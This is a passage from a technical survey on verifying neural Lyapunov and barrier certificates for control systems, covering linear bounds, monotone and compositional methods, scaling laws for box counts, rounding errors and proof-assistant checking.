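The stopping rule weakens the guarantee slightly. The program accepts a candidate once its upper and lower bounds on the minimum of F are within 10⁻⁶ of each other, provided the upper bound is not negative. The true minimum could still be slightly below zero, so the program can accept an invalid certificate, which dReal's tolerance δ cannot cause. The risk is greatest for the quadrotor and the arm, where the required rate of decrease is 10⁻⁶ times the distance from the equilibrium. Wherever that distance is below 1, the tolerance is larger than the required decrease.

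### Linear bounds on the expected value

A verifier can also replace the Lipschitz constant with linear bounds like those α,β-CROWN computes. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti did this for random systems in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) because they considered Lipschitz checks generally very conservative, though scalable to large networks.

They prove safety over a limited number of steps N. Their barrier function B is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state and at most γ at every starting state. At safe states, its expected value may rise by at most β per step. The probability of staying safe for N steps is then at least

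1 − γ − βN.

For example, if γ = 0.01 and β = 0.0002, the system has at least a 97% probability of staying safe for 100 steps. Since B may rise on average, this condition is easier to satisfy than a strict decrease, but the guarantee weakens with every step. Mathiesen and colleagues consider only finite periods because unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, would eventually push the system into an unsafe state.

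Linear bounds work well with averages because the expected value of a linear function depends only on the mean of the noise. In the earlier example, the next state from x = 0.4 is 0.2 + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1. This state is always positive, so 0.2 + w is an exact linear bound on V. The bound's average is 0.2, the true expected value of V, and computing it takes only one noise cell. Interval arithmetic gave 0.3 with one cell and 0.225 with four.

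For each pair of a state cell and a noise cell, the program computes a linear upper bound on B at the next state. It multiplies these bounds by the noise cells' probabilities, adds them up, and subtracts a linear lower bound on B at the current state. The largest value of this difference over all safe cells is a valid β. If the bounds are too loose, the program refines the cells by branch-and-bound.

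Mathiesen and colleagues used networks with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons and compared them with polynomial barrier functions from sum-of-squares optimisation:

| System | State variables | Best polynomial | Neural barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 99.976% | 99.997% |
| Polynomial | 2 | 68.1% | 99.2% |
| Dubins car | 3 | 0% or no result | 87.0% |

Training and verification took a few hours for each network, while the polynomial method needed only minutes for the linear system. Mathiesen and colleagues did not run a Lipschitz grid on the same networks, so their results do not measure how much the linear bounds improved on the grid. The percentages are also not comparable with those for reach-avoid supermartingales, because those certificates have no time limit and also guarantee that the system reaches a target.

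With Gaussian noise, a single large disturbance can carry the system out of the domain. Mathiesen and colleagues set B to zero outside the domain, which keeps the region they have to check bounded. But the proof then covers only the risk of entering the unsafe set before leaving the domain, although their definition of safety also treats a jump from the safe set straight past the domain's edge as a failure. The omitted risk is probably negligible if the safe set is far from the edge compared with the size of the noise.

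### Random systems in continuous time

Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina extended neural supermartingales to continuous time in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024). Such a system follows a stochastic differential equation, dx = f(x)dt + g(x)dB, where B now stands for Brownian motion, a continuous random disturbance. In one variable, the expected rate of change of V is

V′(x)f(x) + ½g(x)²V″(x).

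The second term appears only in a system with noise. It arises because random movements in both directions raise the average of a function that curves upwards. For dx = −x dt + 0.5 dB and V = x², the rate is −2x² + 0.25. The system pulls every state towards zero, but within about 0.35 of zero the noise outweighs that pull, and V rises on average. The target set must therefore contain this interval.

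With several variables, V″ becomes the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. The verifier has to bound both the Hessian and the gradient over each cell. It can use interval or linear bounds for this instead of a Lipschitz constant for the whole expression. The formula also rules out a plain ReLU network, because the network's second derivatives are zero on either side of a crease and don't capture the effect of noise at the crease. For V = |x|, noise raises the average of V at zero, even though V″ is zero everywhere else.

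## Systems with hundreds or thousands of state variables

None of the general-purpose methods handles many more than ten state variables. Hyperlyve handled an epidemic model with ten, and a uniform grid can need billions of cells for a system with six. The largest verified systems come from methods that make extra assumptions about the system. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certified a network of 13,659 oscillators in 787 seconds on a laptop. It assumes the system is monotone, which means a larger state always leads to a larger next state.

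### Why two corners cover a whole box

One state is "larger" than another here if it is at least as large in every variable. A system is monotone if x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y) and raising a disturbance never lowers the next state. Simple traffic models are monotone because extra cars on one stretch of road never reduce the number of cars anywhere one step later.

Alavi and colleagues' smallest example is a road with two segments. Its state is the density of cars in each segment, q₁ and q₂, which range from 0 to 50. Cars enter the first segment at a rate of 8.3. The flow into the second segment is the smaller of 10(1 − e^(−0.1q₁)), the most the first can send, and 10(1 − (q₂/50)³), the most the second can accept. Cars leave the second segment at a rate of 10(1 − e^(−0.1q₂)), and a time step lasts 0.5. Both densities start between 0 and 10, and the road is unsafe if either exceeds 40.

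Take the box in which both densities are at most 25. At its upper corner, (25, 25), the first segment could send 9.18 but the second accepts only 8.75. The next densities are

q₁ = 25 + 0.5(8.3 − 8.75) = 24.8

q₂ = 25 + 0.5(8.75 − 9.18) = 24.8.

Every other state in the box lies below (25, 25), so its next state lies below (24.8, 24.8). One evaluation therefore proves that no trajectory leaves the box.

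A monotone barrier function B turns this into a general rule. Low values of B are safe, which is the opposite of the convention used for h above. The program covers the state space with boxes, each with a lower corner a and an upper corner b, and checks three conditions for thresholds γ ≤ δ < η:

- B(b) ≤ γ for the boxes that cover the starting states;
- B(a) ≥ η for the boxes that cover the unsafe states;
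- for every box, if B(a) ≤ δ, then B(f(b)) ≤ δ.

Suppose x is a state in a box and B(x) ≤ δ. Since a ≤ x, B(a) ≤ δ, and the third check gives B(f(b)) ≤ δ. Since x ≤ b, f(x) ≤ f(b), so B(f(x)) ≤ δ. Therefore, if B is at most δ at the start of a trajectory, it stays at most δ, and the trajectory never reaches an unsafe state.

The corners give the exact minimum and maximum of B over the box, so this check needs no Lipschitz constant or neuron relaxation. The conditions can still fail on a large box. From (40, 40), the next state of the road is (41.7, 37.5), which is unsafe.

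One remedy is the K-step version, which requires B ≤ δ at a state only if B ≤ δ at each of the K states before it. The program checks the first K states from the starting set directly. From (40, 40), the first segment fills to about 46 and then drains. After 100 steps, both densities are near 20. With K = 100, Alavi and colleagues certified the road with four boxes in 0.05 seconds.

The other remedy is to refine the boxes. With K = 1, this took 103,000 boxes, due more to the refinement rule than to the road. The rule in that experiment splits boxes along their longest side, but Alavi and colleagues also describe a rule that shrinks boxes. If B ≥ η at (25, 0) and (0, 25), the program can cut the large box back to 25 in both directions, because B is at least η at every state it discards. There would still be four boxes, and the shrunken one passes with K = 1.

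### The monotone network and the zero-loss theorem

Testing B at sampled states could not prove that it is monotone, so Alavi and colleagues build monotonicity into the network. Their Max-Monotone Network computes several branches and returns the smallest result:

N(x) = min over j of N_j(g_j(x)).

Each g_j reduces the state to one number. The first, g₀, is the largest state variable, and each of the others is the largest of several weighted sums of the variables, with no negative weights. Each N_j is a single-input network, also with no negative weights. Raising a state variable cannot lower any g_j or N_j, so N is monotone for any weights that training produces.

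In principle, such networks can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes on a unit cube, but the proof uses one branch per grid point, so the number of branches grows exponentially with n. The large experiments used three branches. The branch with g₀ suits these experiments well because a state is unsafe in them when any variable exceeds a limit, so the largest variable determines whether a state is safe. Two older monotone architectures failed to certify either a 2,000-variable population model or a 1,000-segment road within 12 hours.

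The training samples are corners, and the loss adds up the squared violations of the conditions there. According to the zero-loss theorem, the system is safe if this loss is zero, because monotonicity extends the conditions from the corners to every state in between.

The theorem requires f to be monotone, which no finite number of simulator queries can establish. Alavi and colleagues treat f as unknown and assume it is monotone based on knowledge of the physics. If that assumption is wrong, zero loss no longer proves that the certificate is valid.

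### Results and baselines

Alavi and colleagues compared their method with Fossil 2.0, which uses counterexamples, and with an earlier Lipschitz method. On a Lotka–Volterra population model with two variables, Fossil took 47.5 seconds, the earlier Lipschitz method needed 85.9 seconds and a million samples, and their method needed 5.2 seconds and nine samples. With three or more variables, neither Fossil nor the earlier Lipschitz method finished within 12 hours, and at 50 variables the earlier Lipschitz method ran out of memory. Their method took 10.1 seconds for 100 variables.

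Neither baseline uses monotonicity, so the comparison mainly measures how much using it helps. The comparison also applied Fossil to systems with more variables than its developers had tested, since all four discrete-time systems that Edwards and colleagues reported have two variables.

These are the new method's results on larger systems:

| System | State variables | K | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
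| Lotka–Volterra | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 62 s |
| Ribosome flow | 500 | 2,500 | 8,001 | 3,712 s |
| Ribosome flow | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | about 14,100 s |
| Freeway traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 542 s |
| Oscillators, all connected | 9,000 | 2 | 9,007 | 396 s |
| Oscillators, power-grid layout | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 787 s |

The ribosome model describes molecular machines moving along a strand of RNA. For the oscillators, the program trained a controller together with the certificate.

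### Is the cost really linear?

Alavi and colleagues prove that the number of simulator queries grows at most linearly with n. The proof assumes that the number of boxes does not depend on n, and it fixes the largest K and the number of training rounds. Under these assumptions, the number of queries has an upper bound that does not depend on n.

The benchmarks violate the first assumption, because covering "at least one of n variables exceeds its limit" takes n boxes, one per variable. These boxes take little compute, since the program evaluates only N at their corners and never runs the simulator from them. Every sample count in the table equals n + 3K + 1. The n samples match the corners of the unsafe boxes, and the rest match three simulated trajectories, one from the top of the starting set and two from the bottom and top of the safe region. A single box therefore covered the whole safe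 region in every case. A system that needed even two cells per axis would need 2^n cells, which is the same exponential growth as a grid.

K can also grow with n. When the ribosome model doubled in size, it needed twice as many steps, and each step updated twice as many variables, which is consistent with the 3.8-fold rise in time. The networks grow too. In the large experiments, the weighted sums in the certificate use about 0.3n² weights, or 56 million for the largest system. Total computation therefore grows faster than linearly with n, even if the number of queries grows linearly.

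Some of these problems are also much easier than their dimension suggests. Suppose every segment of the 1,000-segment road has a density of 20 and the inflow is at its maximum. After one step, no segment's density has risen. By monotonicity, a road that starts below 20 therefore stays below 20. The starting densities are at most 5, so one simulated step is enough for a proof. The program used 151,001 samples because it started from a box of densities up to 40, and a congested road of that length drains slowly.

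The oscillator networks do not need a controller to stay safe. All phases start between 0 and π/16, and the unsafe region begins at π/8. If every phase is π/16 and every input is zero, the oscillators do not affect each other and the phases stay constant. Every starting state lies at or below this fixed point, so by monotonicity no phase ever exceeds π/16. The program did find its certificates without using any equations, but these benchmarks do not show how well it would work on a monotone system whose safety cannot be proved this simply.

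### Systems that are not monotone

Most of the robots and vehicles in the earlier sections are not monotone. For example, if a mass on a spring is further to the right, the spring pulls it back harder, so its velocity at the next time step is lower.

Alavi and colleagues also assume that the unsafe set is upper-closed, meaning that every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe. They prove that under this assumption every safe monotone system has a monotone barrier function. Excessive traffic or drug concentrations fit the assumption, but an obstacle in a robot's path does not, because the space beyond it is safe. The corner checks remain sound without the assumption, but a monotone B that is high at the obstacle is also high at every state above it, so the certificate would exclude all of those states.

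Alavi and colleagues reply that monotonicity costs little generality, because any system can be embedded in a monotone one with more variables. A common embedding replaces each variable by an upper and a lower bound. If one variable pushes another down, the lower bound on the first feeds into the upper bound on the second. This only doubles the number of variables, but the bounds can drift apart even when the real system settles down. Consider

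x₁(t+1) = 0.64(x₁ − x₂)

x₂(t+1) = 0.64(x₁ + x₂).

Each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and brings it about 10% closer to the origin. But if both variables lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the embedding gives bounds of ±0.128 after one step, and these bounds grow by 28% per step until they reach any limit on the variables. No certificate exists for the embedded system because it is unsafe, even though the real system is safe. Different coordinates might help, but someone would have to find them.

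None of the benchmarks in the table uses an embedding. Two months earlier, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour had themselves written in *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) that monotonicity-based methods do not apply when the overall system is non-monotone.

In that earlier work, they required only the subsystems to be monotone. Each subsystem has its own monotone function B_i, which may rise by an amount that depends on the subsystem's state and inputs. If a single matrix inequality holds, these amounts never add up to more than zero across the network, so the sum of the B_i is a barrier function. The connections between subsystems can carry minus signs, so the network as a whole can be non-monotone. Alavi and colleagues show that this method covers every system in which the effect of one variable on another never changes sign, including the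 rotating example above.

That construction treats each variable as a subsystem with all n variables as inputs. The boxes have to cover every combination of inputs, so their number grows exponentially with n unless each variable depends on only a few others. Under this method, a state is unsafe only if every subsystem is in its unsafe range at once. Showing that no single subsystem enters its unsafe range would require a separate proof for each one.

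### Checking a network of subsystems pair by pair

A system does not have to be monotone to be split into parts. In *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024) train a Lyapunov function V_i for each subsystem in isolation, then check that the connections between subsystems are too weak to destabilize the full system. Together, the V_i form a vector Lyapunov function.

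A small case shows the idea. Let dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 0.2x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂ + 0.2x₁, with V₁ = x₁² and V₂ = x₂². The rate of change of V₁ is

−2x₁² + 0.4x₁x₂.

As long as V₁ and V₂ are at most v, the second term is at most 0.4v, so V₁ falls whenever it exceeds 0.2v. The same is true of V₂. If v is 1 at the start, both functions fall to just above 0.2. Repeating the argument with that value as v shows that they then fall to just above 0.04.

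For larger networks, dReal first bounds the effect of each connection on V_i. Each bound involves only the two subsystems that the connection joins. dReal then checks that V_i decreases faster than the sum of these bounds, which involves only one subsystem. Near the equilibrium, quadratic functions and a small matrix test complete the proof. The number of checks grows with the number of connections instead of exponentially with n.

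Liu and colleagues applied this to ten Van der Pol oscillators with two variables each, 20 in all, so dReal never had to handle more than four variables at once. The coupling coefficients lay between −0.1 and 0.1. The next table shows how far they had to scale down the thresholds that they had certified for the separate oscillators:

| Connections | Hidden layers | Remaining fraction of threshold | Verification time |
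|---|---|---|---|
| sparser | 20, 20 | 0.27 | 18,304 s |
| sparser | 30, 30 | 0.33 | 38,521 s |
| sparser | 10, 10, 10 | 0.29 | 46,611 s |
| denser | 20, 20 | none | 2,952 s |
| denser | 30, 30 | 0.23 | 35,831 s |
| denser | 10, 10, 10 | 0.21 | 35,736 s |

Sum-of-squares polynomials kept only 0.15 and 0.09. Even the best network, though, excludes much of the state space. If area is roughly proportional to the threshold, a factor of 0.33 for each of ten oscillators leaves about one part in 65,000 of the combined volume. Some of this loss may be real, because the connections can shrink the true stable region, but some comes from the method's assumption that every neighbour pushes in the worst direction at once. With more or stronger connections, these worst cases add up until no region can be certified, as happened on the denser layout for the network with two layers of 20 neurons.

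The times include repeated rounds and a search for the best scaling factor. Verifying a single oscillator with two layers of 30 neurons takes about 200 seconds, so ten of them account for only about 2,000 of the 38,521 seconds.

### Training on sets until the loss is zero

The loss can also serve as the proof in systems that are neither monotone nor made of parts. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) pass whole sets of states through the network during training. Training stops when the loss reaches zero, which proves the certificate valid, so no verifier runs afterwards. CT-BaB also trains on certified bounds, but uses α,β-CROWN for the final proof.

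The sets are zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. A linear layer turns one zonotope exactly into another, and an activation function adds extra vectors to cover the error. In continuous time, the loss penalises three bounds on a barrier function B:

- the lower bound on B over the unsafe set, unless it is positive;
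- the upper bound on B over the starting set, if it is positive;
- the upper bound on the rate of change of B wherever B might be zero, unless it is negative.

The boundary B = 0 moves whenever the weights change, so the program has to find it again in every round. The program does this by splitting the state space into pieces and discarding those where the bounds rule out B = 0.

To bound the rate of change, the program multiplies a zonotope for the gradient by one for the dynamics, as if the two were independent. For the earlier example with p = 1 + x and q = 2 − x, this gives a lower bound of 0.5 on the product, which is looser than the bounds of 1 from plain intervals and 2 from McCormick relaxation. The method therefore relies on splitting when the gradient varies.

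Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested 13 systems with two to nine variables and succeeded in all ten runs on each. The table compares some of the average times with Fossil's, which come from a faster computer:

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Set-based training | Fossil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 5, 5 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s |
| Darboux | 2 | 8 | 5.2 s | 5.7 s, 90% of runs |
| Lyapunov | 3 | 8 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s |
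| Peruffo | 6 | none | 3.1 s | 12.2 s, 70% of runs |
| Peruffo | 8 | none | 1.0 s | 47.7 s, 80% of runs |
| Ratschan | 9 | none | 1.1 s | 1.6 s |

Fossil succeeded in every run on the nine-variable system, so its failure on the three-variable population model cannot be due to dimension alone.

The results are limited evidence about scaling because, as the third column shows, the network for every system with four or more variables was a single linear layer. B is therefore affine, so its boundary is flat and its gradient is constant. The constant gradient removes the main source of error in the product.

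Networks with hidden layers were less reliable. On the four-variable Peruffo system, the affine function succeeded in every run under all four splitting settings. Networks with one hidden layer succeeded in 40% to 90% of runs, depending on the setting, and those with two succeeded in 30% to 50%. The affine function never succeeded on the Exponential system, so that system needs hidden layers. But even networks with two hidden layers failed in every run on it under the two coarsest settings, and they succeeded in at most 90% of runs under any setting.

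Kranzlmüller and colleagues show that one training round takes time polynomial in the network's width and proportional to the number of pieces that cover the boundary, but they give no bound on the number of pieces. For the Peruffo systems with six and eight variables and the Ratschan systems with seven and nine, the program split the state space along only two axes, which was enough for a flat boundary. A curved boundary may need splits along every axis, and even two pieces per axis would make 512 pieces in nine dimensions.

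## What drives the cost of each method, and what a verified result guarantees

Every verifier in the earlier sections splits a proof into pieces that it can check separately, so its running time is the number of pieces multiplied by the time per piece. The pieces are on-off patterns for an SMT or mixed-integer solver, activation regions for Hyperlyve, boxes for dReal and α,β-CROWN, and cells for a Lipschitz grid. Widening the network and adding a state variable change these numbers in different ways. In the table, N is the number of neurons and n is the number of state variables.

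| Method | Number of pieces | Twice as many neurons | One more state variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 or mixed-integer solver, ReLU network | up to 2^N patterns | squares the limit | same limit, but more of the patterns can occur |
| Z3, polynomial certificate | depends on the degree, up to d^(2^(n−1)) | no change for one layer of squaring neurons | squares the highest possible degree |
| Region enumeration | roughly N^n/n! regions | 2^n times as many | N/(n + 1) times as many |
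| dReal, α,β-CROWN | boxes | looser bounds, so smaller boxes | one more axis to cut |
| Lipschitz grid | cells | more cells only if the Lipschitz bound rises | multiplied by the number of cells per axis |

The formula gives 18,432 regions for 48 neurons and three state variables. Doubling the neurons raises the count to 147,456, and keeping 48 neurons but adding a fourth variable raises it to 221,184. Each region also takes longer to process in higher dimensions. In Yarbrough and colleagues' worst-case analysis, the time to find one region's facets and corners is proportional to N for three variables and to N⁵ for ten.

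Unlike the number of on-off patterns or regions, the number of boxes or cells depends on the margin, the amount by which the condition holds. The same formula describes the box count and the cell count.

### The cell-count law

Suppose F is at least m everywhere, and the verifier's lower bound on a cell of width h is too low by at most C·h^k. The cell passes if this error is below m, so h can be about (m/C)^(1/k). A unit cube with n axes then needs about

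(C/m)^(n/k)

cells. The constant C is larger for steep or strongly curved functions and for loose bounds. The exponent k describes how quickly the error disappears as cells shrink. Lipschitz constants and interval arithmetic have k = 1, and linear bounds on a smooth function have k = 2. A method with k = 3 would need an accurate quadratic bound on every cell. For C = 1 and m = 0.01, the law gives these numbers of cells:

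| State variables | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 22 |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 10,000 | 464 |
| 6 | 10¹² | 10⁶ | 10,000 |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ | 215,000 |

At a million cells per second, the six-variable problem takes 12 days with k = 1 and one second with k = 2. Doubling k doubles the number of state variables that a verifier can handle with the same number of cells. This partly explains why linear bounds beat dReal so clearly on barrier functions. Faster hardware helps less. In this example, a computer a thousand times faster allows three more variables with k = 2, and between one and two more with k = 1.

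Network size affects the number of cells through C, and the effect grows with n. If a wider network doubles C while the margin stays the same, a problem with two variables and k = 2 needs twice as many cells. A problem with six variables needs 8 times as many with k = 2, and 64 times as many with k = 1.

Only the ratio C/m matters, so multiplying V by a constant changes nothing. Wei and colleagues' results for networks trained with different Lipschitz bounds fit this. Doubling the bound less than doubled the time to check the decrease condition, which rose from 293 to 506 seconds for the six-variable quadrotor and from 5.1 to 9.5 hours for the eight-variable arm. If the margins had stayed the same, the law with k = 1 would have given factors of 64 and 256.

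The same work proves versions of the law for its own branch-and-bound program. When the program computes the minimum of F to accuracy δ, the number of boxes grows at most like (1/δ)^n with a Lipschitz constant and (1/δ)^(n/2) with a bound on second derivatives. For a six-dimensional unit cube, the proven limits on the number of boxes are 216 times the numbers in the table, because a box's corners lie further from its centre in higher dimensions and the program's boxes can be twice as long as they are wide.

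In one experiment, the decrease check with Lipschitz bounds alone took 0.17 seconds for a two-variable pendulum and had not finished after four hours for a four-variable cart-pole. With higher-order bounds, it took 0.71 seconds for the pendulum and 13 seconds for the cart-pole. The higher-order bounds were slower on the pendulum because they require derivatives as well as function values for each box, and they needed only slightly fewer boxes there.

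None of the verifiers described so far reaches k = 3. Wei and colleagues come closest, since they also use third derivatives, but minimising a quadratic function over a box is hard in many dimensions. Their program instead bounds the quadratic part term by term, and the error of that step shrinks only like h². Using third derivatives does reduce C, because the program can use the second derivatives at the centre of each box instead of a worst case over the whole space.

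Measured box counts, such as those from Shi and colleagues, follow the law only loosely because real problems differ in more than dimension. The law also assumes that a proof needs small cells everywhere, but the corner check for monotone systems can cover the whole safe region with a single box.

### What ReLU creases do to linear bounds

Linear bounds have k = 2 only where the function is smooth. An unstable ReLU neuron adds an error proportional to the width of its input range, so k drops to 1 in any box where a neuron switches.

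In the six-variable example, a box on a crease has to be 0.01 wide, while other boxes can be 0.1 wide. One flat crease across the cube passes through about 100⁵ = 10¹⁰ of the small boxes, so it can raise the total from a million to ten billion. That is still a hundredth of the number needed with k = 1 everywhere. The increase is smaller if the margin at the crease is large or the neuron has little effect on the output.

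A cut exactly along the crease would remove the error, but α,β-CROWN's input cuts run parallel to the axes and a trained network's creases are usually diagonal, so some boxes always contain part of a crease. Neuron splitting and region enumeration cut along the creases, so they can succeed on ReLU networks where input splitting does not.

The controller can cause the same problem. Wei and colleagues' program bounds the ReLU controller with a Lipschitz constant, so the decrease condition has an error proportional to h, however accurate the bounds on V are. This is probably one reason the quadrotor's decrease check took much longer than its positivity check, which does not involve the controller.

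### Why adaptive splitting helps

A uniform grid has to be fine enough everywhere to handle the smallest margin in the domain. Branch-and-bound uses small boxes only where the margin is small. This saves the most work for Lyapunov functions, because their margins shrink towards the equilibrium.

In the six-variable running example, every variable halves at each step and V(x) is the largest of the |x_i|. At a state with V(x) = r, the margin is r/2, so with C = 1 and k = 1, a cell there can be r/2 wide. If the proof leaves out only the states with r below 0.01, a uniform grid over the box from −1 to 1 needs cells 0.005 wide, for a total of 400⁶, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, cells.

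An adaptive verifier can treat the domain as a series of shells, each twice as large as the one inside it. In the shell between r and 2r, it needs

8⁶ − 4⁶ = 258,048

boxes, whatever r is. Seven shells cover the domain, so 1.8 million boxes are enough. Reducing the excluded radius from 0.01 to 10⁻⁶ takes 13 more shells and brings the total to 5.2 million. On a uniform grid, even halving the radius would multiply the number of cells by 64.

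This works because the margin and the permitted cell size shrink at the same rate as the shell. In continuous time with a smooth V, however, the margin usually shrinks like r². If the verifier uses one Lipschitz constant for the whole domain, C stays fixed as the margin shrinks, and each shell needs 64 times as many boxes as the next one out. A verifier that recalculates its bounds for each box needs fewer boxes, because the gradient of V and the speed of the system are both small near the equilibrium.

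### Guarantees near the equilibrium

Most tools stop at some small radius instead of continuing forever. Yarbrough and colleagues give approximate radii for their own tool and three others:

| Tool | Radius left out | What is known inside |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperlyve | 10⁻⁶ | nothing |
| Fossil with dReal | 10⁻⁴ | nothing |
| LyZNet | 10⁻² | a quadratic Lyapunov function proves convergence |
| Li and colleagues' two-stage method | 0.1, after rescaling | trajectories stay in a small set but may not converge |

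LyZNet is the only one of the four that proves convergence all the way to the equilibrium, even though it leaves out a ball ten thousand times wider than Hyperlyve's. A smaller radius therefore doesn't necessarily mean a stronger guarantee. If a system has a stable linear part, LyZNet's quadratic method could often extend Hyperlyve's proof to the equilibrium too.

Excluding a ball can also weaken the guarantee well outside the ball. Let V = x₁² + 100x₂², and suppose V decreases everywhere outside a ball of radius 0.1 around the origin. The largest value of V in the ball is 1, at (0, 0.1). A trajectory can leave the ball there and drift towards (1, 0), where V is also 1, without violating the decrease condition. The proof therefore guarantees only that x₁ ends up between −1 and 1, a range ten times as wide as the ball. Wei and colleagues calculate their final region in this way. They exclude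 balls with radii from 0.05 to 0.5, partly because a persistent disturbance can stop V from decreasing near the equilibrium.

A numerical tolerance can make a verifier too strict or too lenient. dReal's δ can only make it stricter. The sample code in Li and colleagues' tutorial on α,β-CROWN is slightly lenient instead. It accepts a candidate if

V(next state) < 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶.

The extra 10⁻⁶ lets the condition hold at the equilibrium, so the program does not have to exclude any region around it. This guarantees that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵, because at that level the permitted rise of 10⁻⁶ equals the required 10% fall. Below that level, V can rise or fall.

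### Rounding errors

Rounding can break a property that is easy to prove for exact arithmetic. The SoftSign activation, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x rises, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes does.

Rounding errors can invalidate a robustness certificate even though Lipschitz constants are usually overestimates, which leaves some slack. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows this for image classifiers, using a formally verified certifier that computes with exact fractions and so makes no rounding errors of its own. The certifier guaranteed that no change below a certain size could alter a network's answer, but Murray found smaller changes, between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, that did alter it when the network ran in 32-bit arithmetic. At the sizes that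 matter in practice, 0.14 to 0.3, a search found no false certificates for normally trained networks.

Murray then altered the networks. The attack adds a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers leave too little precision for the small differences between classes. The accuracy of a handwritten-digit classifier fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false at the usual perturbation size of 0.3. On a set of colour photographs, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

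Some Lyapunov tools exclude only a ball about one millionth in size around the equilibrium, so they can be affected by rounding errors too small to matter for an image classifier. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 differ by about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If V is a difference between hidden values of about 1, then at a distance of 10⁻⁶ from the equilibrium, rounding can change V by several percent, which may be as much as V is supposed to fall in one step. This hardly matters for a robot, which is already within a millionth of its target at that point. Deliberately altered weights are a more serious problem, because they can cause large errors anywhere in the state space.

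A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because rounding can make the output jump between two inputs that are arbitrarily close together. Murray instead keeps the exact network's Lipschitz constant, separately calculates how far rounding can move the outputs, and requires a margin that covers both. The theory applies to ReLU but not yet to tanh, whose computation involves rounding of its own. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the certifier that runs in practice is separate Python code without such a proof.

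### Proofs that Lean can check

A "verified" result is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Proof assistants reduce the amount of code that must be trusted, because a small program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean for Lyapunov and barrier functions, but these are short formulas written by a language model, not neural networks.

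The system turns each certificate condition into a separate theorem. Some theorems go straight to Lean, and an SMT solver gets 30 seconds to prove each of the others. If the solver times out or returns only "δ-satisfiable", a language model tries to write a Lean proof and uses the error messages to repair failed attempts. The model can change only the proof, and the system rejects proofs that contain placeholders or extra axioms.

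One of their examples is a two-variable system with a cosine in its dynamics and the barrier function W = 1 − x₁² − x₂². The state cannot leave the unit disc if W is increasing everywhere on the circle W = 0. With the proposed controller, its rate of change is

2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

On the circle, neither x₁² nor x₂² exceeds 1, so the first two terms add up to at least x₁² + x₂² = 1. The product x₁x₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative. The rate is therefore at least 0.3.

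This proof needs no boxes, and the SMT solvers did not find it. Z3 does not support cosines, cvc5 timed out, and dReal requires limits on every variable, which the problem did not include. A person could have added the limits −1 and 1, since they follow from W = 0. With those limits and a margin of 0.3, dReal would probably have finished quickly.

LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 systems. Their certificates required 296 theorems, of which SMT solvers proved 253 and Lean proved 43. When Cao and colleagues ran each method separately on the same 81 certificates, the SMT solvers verified all 41 polynomial certificates and 18 of the other 40, while Lean verified 30 of the polynomial certificates and 34 of the others. Lean took an average of 512 seconds for each polynomial system it verified, compared with 1.65 seconds for the SMT solvers. However, the 253 theorems proved by SMT solvers have no Lean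 proof, so those results still depend on the solvers' code being correct.

Cao and colleagues also rechecked certificates from five earlier tools without tolerances or excluded balls. The tools had verified 19 of 51 systems by their own standards, but only 11 of those results passed the recheck. Five of Fossil's eight certificates passed, as did all four from Vertovec and colleagues' method, whose barrier functions have no condition that vanishes at an equilibrium. A failed recheck does not prove a certificate invalid, since in four cases the answer was only "δ-satisfiable".

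Extending this approach to neural certificates would be harder, because a network has no short formula for a language model to reason about. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) instead defines networks inside Lean and uses Lean to check interval and linear bounds, including bounds calculated by an outside verifier. The verifier's bounds must be correct to pass this check, so nobody has to trust its code.

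TorchLean also addresses differences between the network that is verified and the network that runs. Engineers usually export a trained network to another file format before verifying it, and the conversion can change its behaviour or omit part of the program. TorchLean uses the same definition to run the network and to prove things about it. Its GPU code is outside the proof, so an error there could still make the running network behave differently from the verified one.

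Lean cannot check whether a theorem describes what the engineer wanted. It would accept a theorem that contained either of two mistakes from earlier sections, an exclusion zone that covered half the domain or a target state that was not an equilibrium.

### The model and the real system

Even a flawless proof applies only to the equations in f, not to the physical machine. If f is inaccurate, V can rise despite the proof, as it did for Dai and colleagues' 12-variable quadrotor.

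A proof can allow for model errors up to a known limit. Wei and colleagues suggest treating the difference between the real system and the model as a disturbance and proving that V decreases despite it. The guarantee is then as strong as the evidence for that limit, which has to come from measurements or physics.

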